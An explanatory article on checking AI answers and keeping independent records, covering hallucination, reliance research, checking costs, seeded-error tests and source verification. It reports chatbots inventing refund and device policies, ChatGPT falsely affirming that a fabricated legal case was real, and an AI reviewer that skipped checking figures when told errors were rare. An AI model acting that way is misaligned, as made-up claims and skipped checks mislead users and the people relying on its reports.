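# Verifying AI answers and keeping independent records of events

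## Why a fluent AI answer needs checking

Verifying an AI answer means comparing it with evidence that did not come from the same AI system. Someone who gets a fact from a chatbot can compare it with a source. Someone who reads an AI-written summary of a meeting, or an AI agent's report of changes to a computer system, needs a record of the event that the AI did not write. Both tasks have become ordinary work since people began asking chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, questions they used to answer by searching the web, asking a colleague or looking through files.

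After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot. According to its reply, he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days afterwards. The reply read like a real fare rule, with a procedure and a deadline, but no such policy existed, and the airline refused his claim. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. It is unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot ran on a language model, but a similar thing happened in April 2025 with an AI support bot at Cursor, an AI coding company. The bot answered a developer by citing a made-up new policy that limited each subscription to one device. The story had spread on Reddit and Hacker News before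 co-founder Michael Truell corrected it.

### How a wrong answer comes to read well

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for lay readers, uses the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that breaks off before the year. A model can complete it with 1776 because the preceding words are enough to bring up a fact from its training text. For an obscure treaty, the same calculation also produces a plausible year in a grammatical sentence, but no step in the process checks the year against a source.

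*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a mathematical argument that a model that predicts text well should sometimes generate falsehoods, even under ideal conditions ("hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible false statement). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests make the problem worse. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so guessing gives a higher expected score even when the odds are poor. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests therefore teach them to guess. Kalai and colleagues want existing tests rescored so that they no longer penalize an honest "I don't know".

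*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds another cause. In the later stage of training, people rate a model's answers, and they prefer answers that agree with them. But the paper also reports that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their stated probabilities roughly match how often they are right. Some of the information needed to flag a doubtful answer is therefore in the model, though its prose may not show it.

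### Claims about the world and accounts of events

Three hikers used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in California. The ascent was supposed to take eight hours, but the trip lasted multiple days and ended in a rescue. The county sheriff claimed that Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed, though Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* notes that Gemini's share of the blame is unclear.

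Anyone can check how much water a party needs on Mount Shasta, this week or next year, by looking in a guidebook or asking a ranger. To check what Gemini wrote to the hikers, they would need the saved conversation. If nobody saved it, the only evidence is what people remember and what they tell the sheriff.

AI systems now write both claims about the world and accounts of events. The bereavement discount was a claim about the world. A meeting summary is an account of an event, and so is the message in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating software) lists the tests it has run. Such messages can be false, as a later section describes. A sentence can also mix the two. To check "The committee approved £40,000, the most the rules allow", a reader needs the minutes for the first half and the rulebook for the second.

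When someone doubts a claim about the world, a source for it usually still exists. Checking an AI's account of an event depends on somebody having already kept an independent record, which is a record of the event or decision that the AI neither wrote nor can alter, made without relying on the AI's account. If no such record exists, reading the AI's account more closely cannot make up for it.

### Reliance and independent evidence

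Over-reliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which takes discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A person who doubts every answer shows no more discrimination than one who believes every answer, and under-relies instead of over-relying. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The term goes back to research on automated tools in the 1990s. Ignorance is another cause, because a person with no view of their own and no contrary evidence can accept a wrong answer without any bias towards machines.

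Two pieces of evidence are independent when an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. A chatbot's answers to the same question asked twice are not independent, because whatever caused a mistake in the first can cause the same mistake in the second. A web page whose author copied from a chatbot is not independent of it either, and this is harder to spot. In the Cursor case, the useful evidence came from Truell, who knew the company's policies without asking the bot.

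### Why style is weak evidence

A fluent narrative is a smooth, coherent account whose style says little about whether it is true. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little. In its odds form:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fluent})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

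The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the evidence should change the odds. Suppose 95% of right answers read fluently and 95% of wrong ones do too. The ratio is then 1, so the odds stay the same. If 80 out of 100 answers are right, 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones will read fluently. Of those 95 fluent answers, 80% are right, the same share as among all 100.

These figures are illustrative, and fluency may carry a little information in practice. If 80 of 100 answers are right, and 76 of those and 17 of the 20 wrong ones (85%) read well, the chance that a fluent answer is right rises from 80% to about 82%. Clumsiness would be a more useful signal, since three of the seven clumsy answers would be wrong, but it is rare. Checking the relevant source would help much more if it confirmed 90% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones. Then 72 right answers and one wrong one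 would pass, so an answer that passed would be right about 99% of the time.

Independence matters because likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent checks, each with a ratio of 5, multiply the odds by 25. If the second check just copies the first, the factor stays at 5, and more copies don't change it.

### How often leading models are wrong

If a fluent style doesn't change the odds that an answer is correct, a reader needs to know roughly what those odds are. One current measurement comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It asks each model hard factual questions and deducts marks for wrong answers, but not for declining to answer. The original version of the test, *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software.

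In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46. The description of the net score implies that it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If so, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and the remaining 10% only in part or not at all. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its published figures work out at roughly 59% right and 5% wrong, with the rest partial or withheld. So although Fable 5.1 gave more right answers, its full answers were wrong about one time in four, compared with about one time in fourteen for Carbon.

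The "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis publishes is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Carbon's rate of 11% therefore does not mean that 11% of all its answers were false.

These are hard questions, and the October edition dropped the ones that models had come to answer easily, so the figures overstate how often models err in everyday use. Models have also improved quickly since the benchmark first appeared, when the best net score was 4.8, meaning barely more right answers than wrong.

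Error rates are lower on easier material. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims in encyclopedia articles that language models had written on 2,010 subjects, and found fewer than 2% to be false. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the auditors could confirm fell from 94% to 56%, and nearly all of the difference was claims they could neither confirm nor refute. The paper interprets this to mean that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects. The data don't establish that, because the unverifiable claims may be true or false. A reader's check is therefore most likely to be inconclusive on the subjects the reader knows least about.

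News and public policy fall in between. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and did better than traditional search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some had recurring faults that a reader couldn't detect from the wording, such as old figures presented as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied in all of it.

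### What people do with a wrong answer

Many readers will probably not make up for all this by reading sceptically, because people tend to treat the ease of taking in information, which psychologists call "processing fluency", as a sign of truth. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) suggest that fluent, confident AI output makes people scrutinise it less and weakens the inner signal that would normally prompt slower thinking. They call the result "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

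They ran three experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose items each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Each puzzle had a chat window beside it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which participants could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, always with a short, confident explanation.

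The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. The 121 who worked without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give right advice, 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice, 14 points fewer (the paper's abstract rounds this to 15). These participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they distinguished only slightly between right and wrong advice, following right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

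The 79.8% figure overstates the AI's influence. The planted errors were answers that people tend to reach unaided, and participants without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who "followed" the AI would therefore have given the same answer without it. The 14-point loss is the better estimate of the harm because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

With an assistant that was right about half the time, participants' average accuracy was only about five points higher than without it, but their average self-rated confidence was almost twelve points higher (77.0% against 65.3%). Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

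In the second experiment (485 participants), some people had 30 seconds per puzzle and the others had as long as they liked. In the third (450), some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told after every puzzle whether they had got it right. In both, everyone could use the assistant on all but one puzzle, which served as the baseline. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. For these two experiments, the two AI columns cover only people who opened the chat on at least two puzzles.

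| Experiment and condition | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: laboratory | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| 3: reward and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

Time pressure lowered accuracy everywhere but barely changed the gap between the AI columns. Frequent users with a correct assistant were still far more accurate under time pressure than people who worked alone with no time limit.

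Rewarding accuracy and giving feedback helped participants distinguish right advice from wrong. Among those who opened the chat, the share who rejected wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share who followed right advice rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. More than half still followed the wrong advice. Shaw and Nave combined the payment with the feedback, so nobody can tell from this experiment which of them caused the improvement. This matters outside the laboratory because an employer can reward accuracy but can seldom tell people within seconds whether an answer was right.

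The three experiments and a small extra online sample together included 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The odds of a correct answer were 16 times higher when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to do so.

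Relying on an AI can still be a reasonable general policy, as Shaw and Nave say. Based on the figures from their first experiment, an assistant that was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles would have raised average accuracy, assuming people behaved the same way throughout. But its wrong answers would still have lowered accuracy on those puzzles, and the participants were poor at telling which answers were wrong.

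It is uncertain how far the results apply to ordinary use. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". The tasks were logic puzzles, the assistant was a model from 2024, and the experimenters planted errors in about half of its answers, a far higher rate than leading models now show even on hard factual questions. Rarer errors might do less damage in total, or they might lead people to check less; the experiments did not test this. They also did not vary the assistant's fluency, so it remains a conjecture that fluency made people give in. Participants could solve the puzzles by thinking, and the experimenters told the online participants not to use outside help, whereas Moffatt would have had to look up Air Canada's refund policy.

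## Deciding which answers to check, and testing whether the checks work

Checking every AI answer would use up much of the time that the AI saves, so people have to choose which ones to check. A check is worth making when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on the chance *p* that it is wrong, the chance *d* that the check catches the error, the loss *L* if the error gets through, and the cost *c* of checking. Someone who skips the check loses *pL* on average. Someone who checks loses *c*, plus an average of *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from errors the check misses. Checking is therefore worthwhile when *pdL* exceeds *c*.

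Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and a check costs $15 of an employee's time and catches 60% of errors. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60 if a wrong answer would cost $2,000, but only $9 if it would cost $300. It is worth making when a wrong answer would cost more than $500. If an error is expensive to fix even when someone catches it, *L* should be the loss minus the cost of the repair. *c* should include the time people waste on false alarms.

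Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a version of the rule in which the reviewer also chooses how long to look. In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, a repair takes ten minutes, and an error that slips through takes ten hours to undo. Checking saves time on average if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, a reviewer who balances these times correctly spends less time on drafts from a better AI, but the share of all drafts that go out with an error stays at about 0.85%. In this model, a better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate until it is good enough to go unchecked, whereas easier checking lets fewer errors through.

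### What the rule leaves out

People rarely know *p*. Benchmarks measure it on other people's questions, so an organisation has to estimate it by checking a sample of the answers it gets. Until then, it is safer to guess high. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses a net 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. The opposite mistake, thinking the AI is ten times less reliable than it is, wastes about seven minutes.

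The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $200,000 as equal to a certain loss of $2,000. A large insurer might accept that, but a small firm that would go bankrupt from a $200,000 loss should not, and no sum of money makes up for a fatal drug dose. When the harm is irreversible, the check should be compulsory whatever *p* is.

Errors that repeat across many decisions are easy to undercount. Suppose an AI drafts a refund rule for a template letter that goes to 400 customers, and each wrong letter costs $20. *L* is then $8,000, and one $15 check covers every letter. Counting the loss from only one letter would make it look too small to justify the check. Volume matters even when each error is different. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to produce. Even if better screening halves the agency's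 error rate, it approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### Four levels of checking

Nobody can do this sum for every answer. An organisation can do it once for each kind of task and then assign the task to a level:

| Level | When it applies | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An error would be cheap and easy to undo | Use the answer as it is | Ideas for a team lunch |
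| 1 | Many similar outputs, each with low stakes | Check a random sample against the original material | Summaries of customer calls |
| 2 | Someone will act on a particular claim | Open a source for each claim that the decision rests on | A refund rule quoted to a customer |
| 3 | An error would be very costly or irreversible | Have a second person work out the answer from the original material before seeing the AI's | A drug dose |

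*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 that used a hospital-style version of level 1. AI software drafted 7,545 notes of clinic visits, and physicians evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, which gives a rough measure of *L* as well as *p*. A sample like this represents the other notes only if someone draws it at random, because reviewers who choose their own notes may pick the short ones.

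The person accountable for the loss from a wrong answer should set the level of checking, in writing, before the work starts. For an airline's refund rules, this would be the manager responsible for fares, not the team that runs the chatbot. Reviewers should not set the level themselves, because checking takes their time while somebody else usually bears the loss. They can raise it when a case looks odd, but should need the manager's agreement to lower it.

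### Why checking gets worse as AI gets better

The value of *d* varies. The rarer something is, the more likely people are to miss it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect was much larger in a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

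*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other things about as well as when targets were more common, but they were much more inclined to say that nothing was there. The smaller studies found the largest shifts, which suggests that publication bias may exaggerate the effect. All of the studies used visual searches, so applying the result to people who read AI-written text is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

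Telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to fix this. In *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* (Scientific American), Wolfe suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers radiologists miss in breast screening, and says people have little voluntary control over the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

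Adding reviewers can make a check miss more errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label images show the low-prevalence effect, missing more targets when targets are rare. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced mistakes, but in one study, where 10% of the images contained a target, it increased the share of targets missed. This happens when most individuals miss the target. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 65%. If any one reviewer can reject an answer, only about 22% of errors get through, but false alarms become more common.

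There are fewer studies of people reviewing AI-written text. In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine*. In it, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. If that range covers the individual errors, only about 25% to 35% of the physicians caught each one. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

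More than a fifth of those drafts were wrong, so the low-prevalence effect can't explain much of the result. The physicians may not have been reading closely. If 5% of answers are wrong and a $15 check catches 30% of the errors, the check pays for itself only when an error would cost more than $1,000. With a 60% catch rate, that threshold falls to $500.

Human review sometimes works well. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were common, and the reviewers had good reason to keep looking for them.

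Reviewers who rarely find errors have less reason to look for them. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Bonuses for accuracy give reviewers less financial reason to read carefully as the AI improves. Suppose an employer pays a $1 bonus for each correct final answer, and careful reading catches 60% of errors. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, careful reading earns the reviewer an extra 12 cents per answer on average. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the gain is 0.6 cents, and the employer would have to raise the bonus to $20 to restore the original 12-cent incentive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin,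 Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any bonus scheme based only on the accuracy of the final work, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof assumes that reviewers weigh only pay against effort, which leaves out professional pride and the fear of blame.

Replacing people with an AI reviewer doesn't remove the problem either. Lijo had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the reviewer looked up figures in every brief and no errors got through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat claims about the track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

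### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed in material to test whether reviewers catch it. To run a test, someone outside the review team alters some AI drafts, keeps a list of the changes, and puts the drafts into the normal queue. The reviewers should know that these tests happen but not which drafts are included. Afterwards, that person compares the reviewers' corrections with the list and removes any remaining seeded errors before anyone uses the drafts.

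If reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. If 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, 1,000 answers contain about 50 errors. The reviewers catch about 35 and miss 15, leaving 1.5% of all answers wrong. Given the interval, the true figure could be from about 0.7% to 2.6%. Catching 70 of 100 seeded errors would narrow the interval for the catch rate to about 60% to 78%.

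The catch rate is the *d* in the cost rule. With a 5% error rate and a $15 check, a 70% catch rate puts the break-even loss at about $430. The 20-error test only narrows this to between $350 and $625. That uncertainty doesn't matter for a $2,000 loss, which is well above the range, but a $500 loss falls inside it, so a larger test would be worth running.

A reviewer who objects to every draft will catch all 20 errors, so the organiser also needs to count objections to correct drafts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30; together they caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the results don't show how well the systems distinguish errors from correct work.

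The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes. They tested eight versions of an AI judge on pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as objective errors. A test that contains no omissions will therefore make AI reviewers look better than they are.

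### Why seeded errors may be too easy

A planted error can leave traces that a real error would not. In Lijo's experiment, one kind of planted error was a figure copied from another company, so the same number appeared twice in the brief. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these, compared with 44% to 67% for the other kinds. Omissions are also hard to plant cleanly. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

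Yin and colleagues suggest using real AI errors that people have caught. These look natural, but the test then leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. One way to find some of those is to have a specialist slowly recheck a random sample of answers that reviewers have already passed, working from the original material.

Seeding also makes errors more common, and common errors are easier to find. If a quarter of the drafts in a test contain errors, the result is a poor guide to how well the check would work in a queue where 1% do. It is better to spread the seeded errors thinly over several months.

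Seeding all the time can turn this distortion into a benefit. At many airports, Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners immediately when they spot it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students searching for letters. In one experiment with 32 students, mixing known targets into the real trials, with feedback, raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. Few other remedies have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

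Different kinds of feedback have different effects. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial strengthened the low-prevalence effect, probably because people were repeatedly told they had been right to report nothing. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the planted targets, which made targets seem more common than they were.

The benefit was also limited to the letter the experimenters planted. When students looked for both Ts and Os and only one was planted, they got no better at finding the other. Similarly, a reviewer who repeatedly sees seeded wrong dates may get better at spotting only wrong dates, so the seeded errors should cover every kind of mistake that matters.

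### What a signature shows

A signed statement that someone has reviewed a document is weak evidence that they read it, because people can sign just as easily without reading. The physicians in Biro's study approved every reply they sent, including the wrong ones. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a Knowledge at Wharton summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, warns that compulsory human review can create an illusion of control if nobody rewards the effort it takes. The article is, by its own account, partly AI-generated.

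The number of corrections is more informative. If 5% of answers are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of errors, 500 reviewed answers should produce about 15 corrections, and the chance of no corrections is less than one in a million. If a file has 500 signatures and no corrections, either the AI has become much more accurate or the reviewers have stopped looking for errors. A manager can find out which by running a seeded-error test.

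### When a sample contains no errors

If a careful check of 60 randomly chosen answers finds no errors, the error rate could still be about 5%. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of drawing *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* answers without an error, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out error rates above 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 answers without an error.

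In Lijo's experiment, the AI that drafted the briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. At the costs Lijo had set, checking every figure was only worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong, so it would have been reasonable to stop. To show that a model meets the stricter 0.85% threshold from Lijo's other example, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

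The rule of three assumes the check catches every error. If it catches only 70%, the limit rises to 3/(0.7*n*), and 300 clean answers rule out error rates above about 1.4% instead of 1%. Once the check finds one error, the rule no longer applies, and the limit becomes about 4.7/*n*. The sample must also come from the same model doing the same kind of work, so the count starts again when the supplier changes the model.

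## Requiring sources and checking them

The chatbot reply that misled Jake Moffatt linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel. According to that page, the airline did not give the discount to people who applied after their trip, so following the link would have revealed the chatbot's error. The tribunal did not hold this against Moffatt, because a customer has no reason to suspect that one part of an airline's website contradicts another.

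People who use AI answers at work need a stricter standard. They should use a claim only if someone has opened a source and found that it supports the claim. A link under an answer isn't enough, because software can link to a page that nobody has read.

### Five checks, in order

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued funding notices that required teen pregnancy prevention programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. The notices gave seven footnotes as support. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and non-profit groups suing HHS, checked the footnotes and reported her findings in a sworn declaration. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) recounts that two of the cited articles did not exist. Three others had real authors, but the journals named in the footnotes had never published them. Those authors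 had published work with similar titles elsewhere, but it did not support HHS's claims. Nobody challenged the other two footnotes, but that does not confirm them. In an opinion of 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper described such references as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He appears to have inferred this from the kind of errors, since he did not identify a tool or a user.

Someone checking a reference should first see whether the source exists, because that is the quickest test. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* lists six references that critics could not trace, all from a South African policy paper. One was an article called "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa", supposedly on pages 207 to 217 of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, volume 41, issue 2. A checker can look in that issue's table of contents to see which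 article starts on page 207.

Asking a chatbot whether its source is real is no substitute for checking the source. ChatGPT made up a case that it gave to Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer. When he asked in 2023 whether the case was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases.

A failed search does not prove that a source was invented, because authors mistype titles and websites move their pages. The Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, can sometimes show whether the source existed. The checker doesn't have to find out why the search failed, because under a source requirement the claim stays out until somebody finds a source for it.

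Once a source is found, its author, title, publisher, date and edition should match the citation. A mismatch may be a slip, but in the HHS case mismatched citations led to articles about something else. A genuine page can also be out of date, so a government page from 2023 may be a poor source for 2026 benefit rates.

Next, the checker has to find the passage that supports the claim and check that both describe the same people, quantity and period, with the same degree of certainty. HHS had cited an article for a claim about "adolescent sexual decision-making", but the nearest real article dealt with sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners.

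Smaller gaps between a claim and its source are easier to miss. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, attributes "9 300 confirmed infections" to a campaign that spread password-stealing software. Its footnote cites a news article whose web address refers to 9,300 infected sites. Someone who repeated the figure as 9,300 infected computers would probably be wrong, and would have to open the article to find out.

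A source from a respectable publisher doesn't support a claim if it lacks the relevant passage. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) rated 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave in July 2025. References from Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, had the second-highest average score for authority (3.22 out of 4) but the lowest for relevance (2.03) and accuracy (2.27). These differences are large, though small ones would mean little because one author did the initial scoring.

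A passage can also support a claim without being strong enough to establish it. A company's press release is good evidence of what the company announced but poor evidence that its product works. It helps to ask how the writer could know. According to the summary of the ENISA report, AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of social engineering (tricking people into giving access) worldwide by early 2025. "Reportedly" means that the figure came from another source, so a reader who wants to use it has to find whoever measured it and ask how they distinguished AI-supported phishing from other phishing.

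If the claim matters, the last step is to check whether an independent source agrees. Two newspapers that quote the same press release count as one source. A second source adds little when the first is the authority on the subject, as an airline's published fare rules are on its fares. It adds much more when the claim is a statistic or concerns a disputed event.

The checker should write down the claim, the source, the supporting passage, the date and their own name. This takes a minute. A manager can then test whether people follow the rule by picking ten entries, opening the sources and looking for the passages.

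### Lateral reading and circular sourcing

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers then at Stanford University, watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 undergraduates assess websites on social and political issues. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers scanned the page briefly, then opened new browser tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind it, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better-founded conclusions than the other groups in a fraction of the time.

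To read laterally, the reader searches for the publisher's name with a word such as "funding" or "criticism" and reads two or three results from other organisations before returning to the original page. This suits AI-written material because a website's reputation among people who have dealt with it is harder to fake than polish, which is now easy to produce. The reader should open the search results rather than rely on the AI summaries above them, which did worse than chatbots in NPR's test of false stories.

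Lateral reading can still fail if the other pages also contain AI text. For example, a travel blogger might ask a chatbot about an airline's refund rule and publish its wrong answer, and another chatbot might later cite the blog. A reader who follows the link will find a real page that supports the claim. Readers can avoid this problem, called circular sourcing, by tracing the claim back to someone who decided, measured or witnessed the thing in question, in this case the airline.

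Official documents can also pass on bad references. In May 2026 South African members of parliament asked Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the director-general of the communications department, how fictitious sources had entered its draft AI policy. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, she pointed to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. She did not confirm that the false references came from it, and the investigation was still open. If they did, officials had taken them from a document that probably looked more reliable than a chatbot's answer.

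### What showing sources does

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rely on AI answers more sensibly when they can see sources. In August 2024, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictitious AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each question.

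Kim and colleagues took the questions from children's books of surprising facts and kept 12 that fewer than half of 50 pilot participants answered correctly. Theta gave its answer alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. Each participant saw all four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, in random order. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, supplied the links. All the sources were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate.

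The table gives the percentage of participants whose final answer agreed with Theta's. The last column, the difference between the two percentages, is a simple measure of discrimination.

| What Theta showed | Theta right | Theta wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | +5.2 |
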